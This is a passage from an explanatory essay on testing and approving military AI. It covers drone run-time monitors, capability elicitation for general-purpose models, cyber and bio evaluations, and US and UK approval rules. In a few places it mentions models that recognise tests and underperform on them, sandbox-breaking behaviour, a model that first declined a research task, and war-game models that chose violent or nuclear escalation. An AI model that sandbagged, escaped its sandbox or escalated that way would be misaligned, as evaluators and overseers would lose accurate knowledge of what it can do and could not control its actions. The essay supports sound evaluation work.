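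This is good evidence that the method works on a real aircraft, although Singletary runs a company that develops such software. The mathematical guarantee applies to a simplified model of the aircraft, a point mass flying without wind. The monitor supervised a human, so the flights did not show how it would handle a neural network's commands. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses a hypothetical flight test that would show this. In the test, a network rejoins a formation while a monitor enforces a fence and prevents collisions. The plan includes separate flights with a scripted controller, which would let engineers check the monitor without depending on the network's behaviour.

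### Errors that the monitor misses

If the drone mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier and dives at it, its speed, height and position may all be within their limits, in which case the monitor would not intervene. To catch the error, the monitor would need another recogniser to tell buses from troop carriers, and nobody can verify that one either.

Commanders can use a monitor to limit the harm from such mistakes. In the earlier farmland example, the recogniser wrongly reported 95 of 1,900 civilian vehicles as military trucks. If a virtual fence kept the drone away from four-fifths of that traffic, the same error rate would produce 19 false reports. But the fence would also protect any military trucks outside it.

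The monitor also relies on its own sensors. Jamming that shifts the drone's estimated position by a kilometre shifts the fence by a kilometre too, unless the monitor can check the drone's position another way. The monitor also needs a safe action to fall back on. A drone can usually break off an attack and climb, but once it has released a bomb there may be no safe action left.

### DARPA's search for guarantees about generative models

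These methods can check little of the general-purpose models that a planning staff might use. In one competition task, a language model turned each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network then classified the list. The winner proved 418 of the 1,080 queries and disproved the other 662, but its proofs cover only the small network. Verifying a whole language model would be harder, because some models, such as those in the open Llama family, have billions of weights, and because "a sound plan" is even harder to define than "a tank".

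DARPA is looking for a different kind of guarantee. *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), its solicitation, invited mathematicians to derive results about what generative models can do, and separate teams to test those results on Llama and other open models. The programme has three levels. The first concerns specific problems, where researchers use a model's performance on some questions to predict its performance on others, such as calculating the fuel needed by one more convoy. The second concerns whole classes of problems and combinations of them, such as planning routes and calculating fuel together. At the third and highest level, researchers try to work out which model designs suit a class of problems, if possible before anyone trains the model.

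For specific problems, DARPA wants predictions within 5 per cent of the test value. If a model scores 80 on the test, the prediction should fall between 76 and 84. The staff would then know that about one answer in five is wrong, but not which ones. That would be useful, but much weaker than the ACAS Xu proofs, which cover every input in a region.

One suggested tool is Lipschitz continuity, a limit on how quickly a function can change. If the limit is *K*, moving the input by a distance *d* moves the output by at most *Kd*. With a small enough *K*, testers could infer what happens between tested points, as engineers do with a warhead casing. For large networks, the values of *K* that researchers can prove tend to be too high to help, for much the same reason that interval bounds are loose.

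The agency's web page for the programme, also called *Artificial Intelligence Quantified*, explains that ordinary tests are not enough because they are designed like quizzes for people, and a model that answers a question correctly may fail when someone rewords it. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) announced a $3.7 million contract to build an evaluation framework for the programme.

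DARPA planned two 18-month phases and told bidders to budget for a start in January 2025, so on that schedule the work would end in early 2028. Patrick Shafto, who manages the programme, reviewed its first year in a keynote at a machine-learning conference in 2026. He wrote in the abstract, *Combining theory and benchmarks*, that there was still "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment". He mentioned "promising avenues" but did not cite any guarantee the programme had achieved.

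*AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026) describes CLARA, a newer DARPA programme that aims to build systems combining machine learning with automated reasoning, so that users can check results by logical proof. Such a system might prove to a planning staff that a convoy has enough fuel for its route, if the distances and fuel figures are right. It could not prove that the route is a good choice without a formula for what makes a route good.

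## Finding out what a general-purpose model can do

Testers can check a warhead against its written requirements. They have no such requirements for a planning staff's general-purpose model, because its developers trained it to predict text and give useful answers, not to do any particular military task. According to DARPA's *Creating the AIQ Test* (2024), nobody could yet explain when and why a generative model's abilities appear. Testers therefore have to decide which abilities to look for and run experiments to find out whether the model has them.

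### Building the inventory

Testers start by choosing missions and threats. For the planning staff, missions might include drafting a supply plan or comparing two routes. Threats are the harmful things the model might do or help someone else to do, including things unrelated to planning. Bad advice is also a threat. Fujimoto and Benz describe war games in which researchers told five language models to act as national decision-makers. All five escalated the conflict, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation. Testers can easily miss such rare choices, because a model that makes one in 1 per cent of games has only an 18 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 20 games.

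The next step is to turn each mission or threat into tasks that someone can score. Some tasks, such as calculating the fuel a convoy needs, have a right answer, but experienced officers have to grade a whole plan, preferably without knowing whether a person or the model wrote it. The tasks should also be new, because a model may reproduce the solution to a published one from its training data. For this reason Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, turned to searching real software for unreported flaws. A planning staff could similarly test a model on an unpublished exercise.

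The next step is capability elicitation. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025), from the British AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the common techniques. Testers can prompt the model to break a problem into parts, give it a command line or internet access, or generate several answers and pick the best. They can also put it in a scaffold, software that leads the model through a task step by step, runs the tools it calls and returns the results. Testers who have the model's weights can train it on worked examples. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as increasing training compute 5 to 20 times would have.

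Testers should hold back some tasks, as with the recogniser's images, to measure the setup they choose. They also have to decide whose efforts they are imitating. A lone criminal may be able to do little more than write prompts, while a hostile state can pay for specialists and large amounts of compute.

Safeguards can distort tests of what a model can do. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when Fable blocks a high-risk cybersecurity request, an older model answers instead. Anyone who tested Fable's ability to attack networks would therefore partly be measuring the older model.

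Scores are hard to interpret without a human standard, so testers give experts the same tasks under the same time limit. They also need to compare officers alone, the model alone, and officers using the model. Suppose these produce acceptable plans 50, 65 and 60 per cent of the time, respectively. Testing only the model would not show that officers do better with it than without it, but worse than if they had accepted its plans unchanged.

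Finally, testers report the model's success rate as a range. Suppose the model completes 42 of 100 new planning tasks in the best setup they tried. Its true success rate in that setup is between about 32 and 52 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The lower figure is a reasonable lower bound on what the model can do with such tasks, but a better setup might raise its success rate above 52 per cent.

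### What successes and failures prove

Let *S*(*e*) be the model's success rate with elicitation method *e*. Its capability, *C*, is the highest value of *S*(*e*) over all possible methods. Testers try only some of them, so

highest *S*(*e*) among the methods tried ≤ *C*

A successful test sets a lower bound on what a model can do, but a failed test sets an upper bound only if no untried way of eliciting the capability would do much better. Verification software can sometimes cover every input to a network, but nobody has a way to cover every prompt, tool and scaffold. This would make it hard to verify compliance with any treaty that set a ceiling on a capability.

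Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) shows how testers can underestimate a model if they stop after its first failures. A researcher asked Claude Mythos Preview to improve on the best attacks against AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. At first the model did not attempt the task and replied that improvement was impossible, and the first runs ended with reports that there was nothing easy to find. The researcher then sent a few short messages, none containing any cryptography, that told the model to look for new ideas worth publishing and not to switch to another cipher. About a week later the model had an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier ones. The attack works only on a version of AES with 7 rounds of scrambling instead of 10, and it is still far too slow to use.

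Testers can also miss a capability if they make too few attempts. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about 1,000 times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, at a total cost of under $20,000. One run, costing less than $50, found a 27-year-old flaw. If each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding such a flaw, a tester who makes 20 runs has a 2 per cent chance of finding one, while an attacker who makes 1,000 runs has a 63 per cent chance. Models can also recognise tests and underperform on them.

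Testers need to check even a model's successes. The model found the AES attack in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Testers must also make sure they gave the model no help that the real user would lack. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which models could submit repeated answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The extra attempts raised the success rate by 25 percentage points when the testers said whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when they did not. A hacker gets this kind of feedback, because an attack either works or fails. A planning staff usually learns whether a plan was sound only after using it, so the smaller gain is the better guide to how much extra attempts would help with planning.

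### How much elicitation adds

Researchers have found gaps between basic and better elicitation that range from almost nothing to more than 40 percentage points. The largest came from a scaffold that one model wrote for another. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports that the small model GPT-5.4-mini averaged 48.8 per cent on four benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, without a scaffold, and 91.2 per cent with the best scaffold, which the stronger GPT-5.5 wrote. Part of the gain is due to GPT-5.5, because such scaffolds turn some of the reasoning into ordinary code. This hardly matters to a defender, since an adversary could also use both models.

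The choice between ordinary scaffolds also affects measured performance. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds each on 139 questions that involved web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. For Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, the best scaffold beat the worst by 28 points. That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and counting them as failures halves the gap to 14 points. One scaffold also had different tools, so the comparison is not fully controlled. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but the results did not support this. Starace also cites an earlier comparison with a gap of similar size, in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33 per cent of a set of programming problems with little elicitation effort and 62.2 per cent with a lot.

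Compute used during the test is another part of elicitation. Testers usually count it in tokens, the short pieces of text a model reads and writes. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues raised the limit from 64,000 tokens to 5 million, which added about 12 points on average. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising it from 1 million to 10 million also added about 12 points, but they used only 12 problems, so that figure is rough. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, nearly doubling an already large limit added almost nothing.

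| Source | Model and test | Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI4AI at Test-Time* | GPT-5.4-mini, four benchmarks | No scaffold to best scaffold | 42 |
| Starace, citing earlier work | Claude Sonnet 3.5, programming | Low to high effort | 29 |
| Starace | Claude Opus 4.7, harder assistant tasks | Worst to best of three scaffolds | 14 to 28 |
| McFadyen and colleagues | Six models, Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million tokens | 12 |
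| McFadyen and colleagues | Six models, SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million to 30 million tokens | 0.3 |

To see whether a model was still improving when the tokens ran out, McFadyen and colleagues calculated the slope at the end of the curve:

*g* = (*y*(*B*) − *y*(*B*/2)) / log 2

*B* is the largest budget, *y*(*B*) is the score at that budget, and the logarithm is to base 10. *g* is the number of points that ten times as many tokens would add if the score kept rising at the same rate. For example, a score of 37 at 5 million tokens and 40 at 10 million gives a *g* of about 10. The team treated a *g* below 1 as a sign of diminishing returns. On a set of 71 hacking tasks, all ten models tested still had a *g* above 1 at 50 million tokens, so the tests had not reached any model's limit.

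Other cyberattack tests also show that a model's measured ability depends on its token budget. The Decoder reports that for about 8 per cent of the AI Security Institute's cyber tasks, models succeeded only with more than 10 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that models' progress through simulated networks rose steadily with the logarithm of the budget, by up to 59 per cent between 10 million and 100 million tokens. The institute also found that newer models make better use of extra tokens, so a budget that was adequate for testing last year's model may be too small to show what this year's can do.

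A model may be able to score higher even after its curve has flattened. More tokens added almost nothing on SWE-Bench Pro, but greater elicitation effort nearly doubled Claude Sonnet 3.5's score on a related set of programming problems. If the planning staff in the earlier example allowed for an undiscovered gain of 29 points, their range would run from 32 to 81 per cent, though the upper figure would be an informed guess.

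### Abilities that nobody planned

Testers can elicit an ability only if they think to look for it, and developers have not always known what to expect. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was much better at finding and fixing software flaws than at exploiting them. Mythos Preview followed a month later and was good at exploiting them, a skill Anthropic had not planned. Besides the Firefox attacks, Carlini and colleagues report a test on about 7,000 entry points in open-source software, in which Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs and Opus 4.6 took full control of none. Some Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way into a system overnight and had a complete, working attack the next morning. A few months later, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had crossed the company's "critical" cybersecurity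 threshold and that only trusted testers would have the model's strongest abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

Months later, in July 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview, which had already found programming errors in encryption software, could also find flaws in the underlying mathematics. One flaw was in HAWK, a proposed method of signing digital messages that was not yet in use but had survived two years of expert review in a US standards competition. Finding it took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, and the person guiding the model was not a specialist in that branch of cryptography. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the work of recovering a secret key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic says that a year earlier language models could not break even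 the most basic ciphers.

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics and have always existed. They are not an immediate threat to the public, and they do not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies had planned to move their own systems to those standards over several years, and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

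The two companies told the US government first and are keeping their methods secret. A foreign government can therefore conclude that the ability exists but cannot tell which of its own systems are at risk. Since two laboratories found weaknesses independently, a third might be able to as well.

This kind of testing is itself hazardous, because a successful test may produce a usable attack. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the National Security Agency asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research. The companies answer that early discovery gives defenders time to act, and that stopping would not prevent adversaries from finding the same flaws. Their argument is strong here because a replacement is ready, but it would be weaker for a flaw that nobody knew how to repair.

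### The evidence on biology

Testers can't ask volunteers to make a biological weapon, so they set safer tasks that need some of the same skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. This is better evidence than a written quiz, because someone can have the correct answer and still lack the practical skill to do the laboratory work.

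The trial's result is still compatible with some benefit. If 10 per cent of novices would succeed without a model, a trial with about 76 people in each of two groups would have a four-in-five chance of detecting an increase to 28 per cent, and would often miss a smaller one. The trial also tested only novices, and the models they used were more than a year old by late 2026.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached the lower threshold but not the higher one. In November 2026 it concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached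 the higher threshold either.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a commentary on the release, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes some of the evidence for that conclusion. Teams that included experts used the model on demanding research problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports produced with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Most participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. These are opinions, which are weaker evidence than timing a team that works unaided. Other results count against the conclusion. No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new or important.

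Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is probably below the higher threshold, but doubts that this method would detect a step change in advance, and asks what result would have counted as crossing the threshold. Both objections are sound. Anthropic seems to have set no figure comparable to the energy that a warhead's second stage needs. The low feasibility scores also come from one particular setup. The teams reported significant problems with the software and tools around the model, so better tools might have produced better reports.

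### How inventories age

An inventory that listed research-level mathematics as a weakness of general-purpose models in July 2025 would have been badly wrong 14 months later. In July 2025 the top score on Tier 4, the hardest level of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, was about 5 per cent. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

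Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, then declared the tier saturated. Once models score close to full marks, a test cannot detect further improvement. Carlini and colleagues had the same problem with Mythos Preview, which nearly saturated their existing cybersecurity benchmarks. Testers therefore have to keep writing harder tasks. The AI Security Institute moved from questions in a chat window to hacking puzzles and then to simulated networks within about three years. Near the middle of that period, the best models could barely complete tasks meant for beginners.

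An entry can also go out of date while the model's weights stay the same. GPT-5.4-mini's average score nearly doubled after GPT-5.5 wrote a scaffold for it. A planning staff that froze its model would still need to retest it whenever better scaffolds appeared. Each entry should therefore record the date, the exact version, the scaffold, the number of attempts and the token budget. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a range of budgets and comparing old and new models at matching budgets.

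### Looking inside the network

If researchers could read a model's abilities from its weights, they would not have to guess which prompts to try. The usual obstacle has been that a single neuron, or unit of the network, seems to respond to several unrelated concepts. Two results from late 2026 challenge that view. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are understandable, and estimated that about 90 per cent of those in one open language model have one main function if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* reported that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

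These findings suggest that neural networks are more readable than Fujimoto and Benz assumed when they judged that interpretability could not yet provide conclusive evidence, but the findings do not yet overturn that judgement. An ability such as breaking into a computer network depends on many neurons working together over thousands of steps. If researchers understood 90 per cent of neurons, and an ability depended on 20 chosen at random, the chance that they understood all 20 would be about 12 per cent. Even with a complete list of what each neuron does, researchers could not calculate a model's success rate on a 32-step attack, because nobody has equations that connect the two.

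The scaffold is another difficulty because it lies outside the network and can add 40 points to a score. Interpretability is more useful for suggesting what to test. For example, if researchers found many neurons related to a particular type of software flaw, testers could add tasks involving that flaw. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic uses interpretability in this supporting role, alongside monitoring during training and tests by outside organisations.

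### The evaluation system that the Pentagon sought

In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US armed forces, asked companies for a system that could test any vendor's AI. It ran the programme, MYSTIC DEPOT, with the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* (2026) describes two parts. One is a set of benchmarks for government work, with methods for breaking jobs into tasks, scoring them, setting baselines and stopping vendors from gaming the tests. The other is the "harness", software that connects to a model, runs the tasks, scores the answers and reports the results. The harness has to work on classified networks, including ones with no outside connection.

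The unit also wanted to simulate poor communications and to attack models automatically with hostile prompts. Experts would compare people alone, AI alone and the two together on both workload and results. Michael Peck, writing in Military Times, quotes a requirement to assess new models continuously "as they are released".

Such a system would automate much of the procedure described above, and frequent retesting would help with ageing. It would be less good at finding surprises, because the benchmarks would measure what officials already considered important. Staff would still need time for open-ended searches like the one that exposed HAWK.

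Fairness is harder to achieve. Peck reports that the system must give "no systemic advantage to particular architectures or vendors", which seems to be a reason to test every model in one common scaffold. But in Starace's experiment, a scaffold that divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater beat a simpler one on the harder questions for Anthropic's models but not for Google's or OpenAI's, so either choice would have favoured some vendor. The unit could publish two scores for each model, one in a common scaffold and one in the best scaffold found for it, with the same token budget. The second score takes longer to obtain, and the Pentagon's leaders were pressing at the time for AI to reach users faster.

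## Deciding whether the evidence is enough to field a system

An official puts a drone into service by signing an approval, often with less evidence than the testers wanted and while a unit is already asking for the weapon. The laboratory directors who certify the US nuclear stockpile each year can rely on decades of explosive tests and on equations that connect the results. By contrast, an official who approves a vehicle recogniser has test scores from a limited set of conditions, for a network that its developers may retrain next month.

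### Six questions before signing

The official needs to know what the developer claims the system can do, under which conditions, and who supplied the evidence. The official also needs to know which changes would require a new test, who will monitor the system in use, and who can withdraw it. The order of these questions matters because nobody can judge evidence without knowing what claim it is meant to support.

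The drone's developer makes a claim about the recogniser's error rates. Because the official is approving a weapon, there should also be a claim about attacks, for example that no more than 1 in 100 attacks made without a radio link will hit a civilian vehicle. The second claim can be false even if the first is true, because a larger share of the recogniser's reports are false where military trucks are rare.

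The approval should repeat the operating conditions in the claim, and the drone's software can enforce some of them. A clock, an altimeter and a virtual fence can stop the drone from attacking by itself at night, from above 300 metres or in a town. No instrument on board can detect whether the enemy has begun to camouflage its trucks, so the commander has to watch for that.

The official should ask who collected the test images and on how many separate flights. Testers who report to the programme's manager have a reason to accept a doubtful pass. The official should also ask how many earlier versions failed, because if enough inadequate versions are tested, one will probably pass by luck.

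The approval should list the changes that require a retest, because once the drone is in use everyone involved has a reason to call a change minor. The list would include retraining, a new camera, a new region or season, and new enemy paint or decoys. Rerunning a million stored images through a retrained network takes little effort and would show whether it had lost older skills, but only new flights can show how it performs with a different camera.

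Monitoring is the hardest of the six for this drone. It attacks by itself mainly when jamming has cut its link, so no video of those attacks comes back, and the drone destroys its own recording when it flies into its target. A partial remedy is to run the recogniser in the background on flights that an operator still controls and log how often it disagrees with the operator. If the disagreement rate rises from 4 to 12 per cent in a month, something has changed, even if nobody yet knows whether the recogniser or the operator was right.

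A flaw in the software affects every drone that runs it, so a named officer outside the office that bought the drones should be able to switch off autonomous attacks across the fleet within hours. Drones in crates near the front may never receive the order, so the software could instead let permission for autonomous attacks expire after, say, 60 days unless someone renews it. However, a unit with poor communications may then be unable to renew the permission and lose the function when it needs it most.

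### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. Its testing rules cover every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, however the department buys it. The armed services must test each weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts, and look for unanticipated behaviour. If the weapon contains AI, they must also show they can quickly reprogram it with new data. After any later change, they must test again to confirm that critical safety features still work. The service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the weapon's design or surroundings that call for more testing.

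The directive calls for "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will function as anticipated, but it sets no pass mark. Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. That flexibility suits a rule that covers everything from missile interceptors to small drones, but it also means that two officials could read the same test report and reach opposite decisions without breaking the rule.

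Some autonomous weapons need senior approval as well, at two stages:

| Stage | Who must approve | What they check |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | A design that allows human judgement, plans for testing, a preliminary legal review |
| Before fielding | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Tests under realistic conditions, proof of quick reprogramming, monitoring, training, a legal review |

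The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause does not cover the testing rules.

Whether the drone needs the review depends on how its crew uses it. If an operator selects one truck and the drone loses its link while flying at it, the directive treats the drone as semi-autonomous and requires no senior review. If the crew sends it to search a stretch of road for any military truck, it is an autonomous weapon, because choosing a type of target does not count as selecting a target. The model's weights are the same for both uses. Commanders may not switch from the first use to the second without approval, but the only technical barrier may be a software setting. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need updating, and notes that people cannot agree on what "autonomous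 weapons" means.

The directive excludes cyber tools and systems that are not weapons, so it does not cover the planning staff's general-purpose model. It also would not require approval for a model that broke into an enemy's network by itself, although that is the kind of ability that has most surprised developers.

The directive requires a new review if an approved weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those reviewed. Retraining the recogniser on pictures of melting snow would change most of its weights, yet officials could reasonably call the result the same system. The directive is even vaguer about withdrawal. It requires that operators be able to deactivate a weapon, but doesn't explicitly make any official responsible for taking a faulty type out of service.

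### Orders to move faster

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation heads an independent office that approves test plans for major weapons and judges the results. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff, and ended its contractor support. He described this as cutting duplicated work. Directive 3000.09 still makes the office responsible for standards for realistic testing of autonomous weapons and for rules on collecting data after fielding, so fewer people must do this work as the number of such weapons grows.

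Hegseth's AI strategy followed in January 2026. The Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the defence department, aims to start using the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. The strategy lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the barriers to rapid fielding. It also sets up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks".

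The strategy does not name any testing rule that the board may waive, but its wording could cover Directive 3000.09 because the directive is department policy, not a statute. The board reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before its development. The department's chief AI office, which issues guidance on testing AI, has also reported to that under secretary since August 2025.

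Thirty days is very little time to evaluate a general-purpose model, since just checking Mythos Preview's attack on AES took nearly that long. Evaluators could rerun an existing set of scored planning tasks in a month, especially with the automated system the Pentagon sought in March, but they would have little time left to look for abilities that nobody had listed. The strategy also ties future funding mainly to measures of use and mission impact. Heavy use shows that officers find a tool convenient but is weak evidence that its plans are sound.

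On 5 June, President Trump signed a broader order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It tells agencies to adopt AI faster, but also to ensure that the technology is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security. The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Testers can show this only for the conditions they think to try.

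The memorandum also gave Hegseth 90 days, until early September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews after that. News searches in December 2026 found neither a revised text nor a report of one, so the 2023 version is the latest known. An unpublished revision is possible, since NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon changed its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it.

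Michael Horowitz, the former official responsible for updating the directive in 2022, was not very worried about a new version. He explains in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that the armed forces have their own reasons to want reliable weapons. Several senators wanted a firmer guarantee. As of June, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the department to tell Congress about incidents involving autonomous weapons. The Barrier Removal Board would have no power over rules in a statute.

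The next large decisions may fall to a new organisation. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the leaders of Project Agincourt, the team setting up the command, want to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command working at a basic level by 1 October. They also want it to have some of the powers of a separate armed service, including the power to buy equipment. None of the milestones that Vincent lists concerns testing. If the same headquarters buys drones, fields them and answers for how many it fields, the official who signs off will need evidence from someone outside it.

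### GAO's review of ten projects

On 14 October 2026 the US government's audit office published a rare look at how such projects work in practice. For GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, auditors asked ten parts of the defence department about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the full split of the answers:

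| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Risks in operational use | 6 had identified some, 4 had not |
| Requirements that matched the department's principles for responsible AI | 4 had none |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | 7 expected it, 3 did not know |
| Oversight bodies | 9 had set one up or begun to |

The four offices that had identified no risks are more worrying than the six that had, because testers can design a trial around a known risk. The three that did not know about monitoring could not have answered the official's fifth question. But the review's director, Alissa Czyz, explained in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that some of the projects were at an early stage. Their monitoring plans may not have existed yet.

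The department had reported 378 AI projects by February 2026, and GAO cautions that findings from ten of them do not establish how common these gaps are. The offices answered the survey between June and August 2025, before Hegseth's strategy, so it cannot show whether the push for speed has made things better or worse.

GAO's findings about the staff responsible for this work do not depend on the survey. The division that promotes responsible AI had filled 3 of its 10 posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished in April. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the council meant to settle problems between departments did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. KJZZ reports that the Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and to deal with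 the staff shortage, but had done neither by 22 October.

### Britain's procedure

Britain sorts AI projects by risk, whether or not they choose targets. Its main rule is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), which the law firm Burges Salmon summarises in *Implementing Dependable AI in Defence*. An ethical risk assessment determines how senior the approving official must be, and each defence organisation appoints a senior officer who is accountable for responsible AI. According to Burges Salmon, guidance for suppliers calls for repeated assurance and for "system cards", which describe the risks of the whole system and not just the model.

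Under this procedure a planning staff's model would get a risk assessment before use, while Directive 3000.09 would not apply to it. The weakness is that somebody has to rate the risk, and a project team in a hurry will prefer a low rating. The American test is whether the weapon can select and engage targets by itself, which leaves less room for a convenient answer, although the drone shows that it leaves some. Britain is under the same pressure to hurry, and *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* describes a new taskforce for getting AI to the front line quickly.

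### Fielding early or testing first

Hegseth's strategy states the case for speed in one sentence: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It gives no figures for either risk. An official can at least set out what such a comparison would need. Let *D* be the months that more testing would take and *L* the lives lost in each month without the drone. Let *p* be the chance that it has a serious flaw, *c* the chance that the extra testing would find the flaw, and *H* the lives that the flaw would cost before somebody withdrew the drone. Fielding now saves more lives if

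*D* × *L* > *p* × *c* × *H*

Suppose that testing takes three months, that four soldiers die each month because they lack the drone, that *p* is 0.2 and *c* is 0.5. Twelve soldiers would die during testing. If the army would notice a flaw after 60 deaths, testing saves 6 lives on average, so the official should sign. If nobody is monitoring and the flaw would kill 200 people before anyone acts, testing saves 20 on average, so the official should wait. These figures are invented, and real ones would be guesses. The official must also decide whether a foreign farmer's life counts the same as a soldier's. But the example shows that an official who has good answers about monitoring and withdrawal can justify fielding a system sooner.

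Supporters of early fielding also argue that field use produces evidence no test range can, which is largely true of hardware. The US Army learned things from the heat, wind and flat batteries at Fort Irwin that a simulation would probably have missed. Field use produces less evidence about recognition, because nobody in battle counts the trucks a drone misses. The directive allows a useful middle course, because it does not count tests, exercises and experiments as fielding. A unit can try out a drone for months before the final review, provided it does not use the drone in operations.

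The third argument is that developers can correct faults within days. This is true once somebody has noticed the fault, and fast updates are an advantage over an engineered weapon whose parts a factory must replace. But each new version needs retesting, so an army that updates every week needs a test it can run that often.

The main argument for testing before deployment is that short trials do not reveal rare failures. A fault that affects one attack in 1,000 has about a 26 per cent chance of appearing in 299 trials. But a small first deployment protects people better than a long test programme against faults that appear only in conditions the testers never sampled.

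Testing a system before fielding it can also speed up adoption. A unit that sees its drone hit a school bus may stop using that type of drone altogether, even in conditions where it works well, just as the pilots switched off DARPA's dogfighting software. The Pentagon argued in 2022 that responsible AI would build trust and so speed up adoption. In Military Times, Owen Daniels of Georgetown University similarly says that responsible AI should be considered the same as "operationally effective AI".

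### Anthropic's refusal

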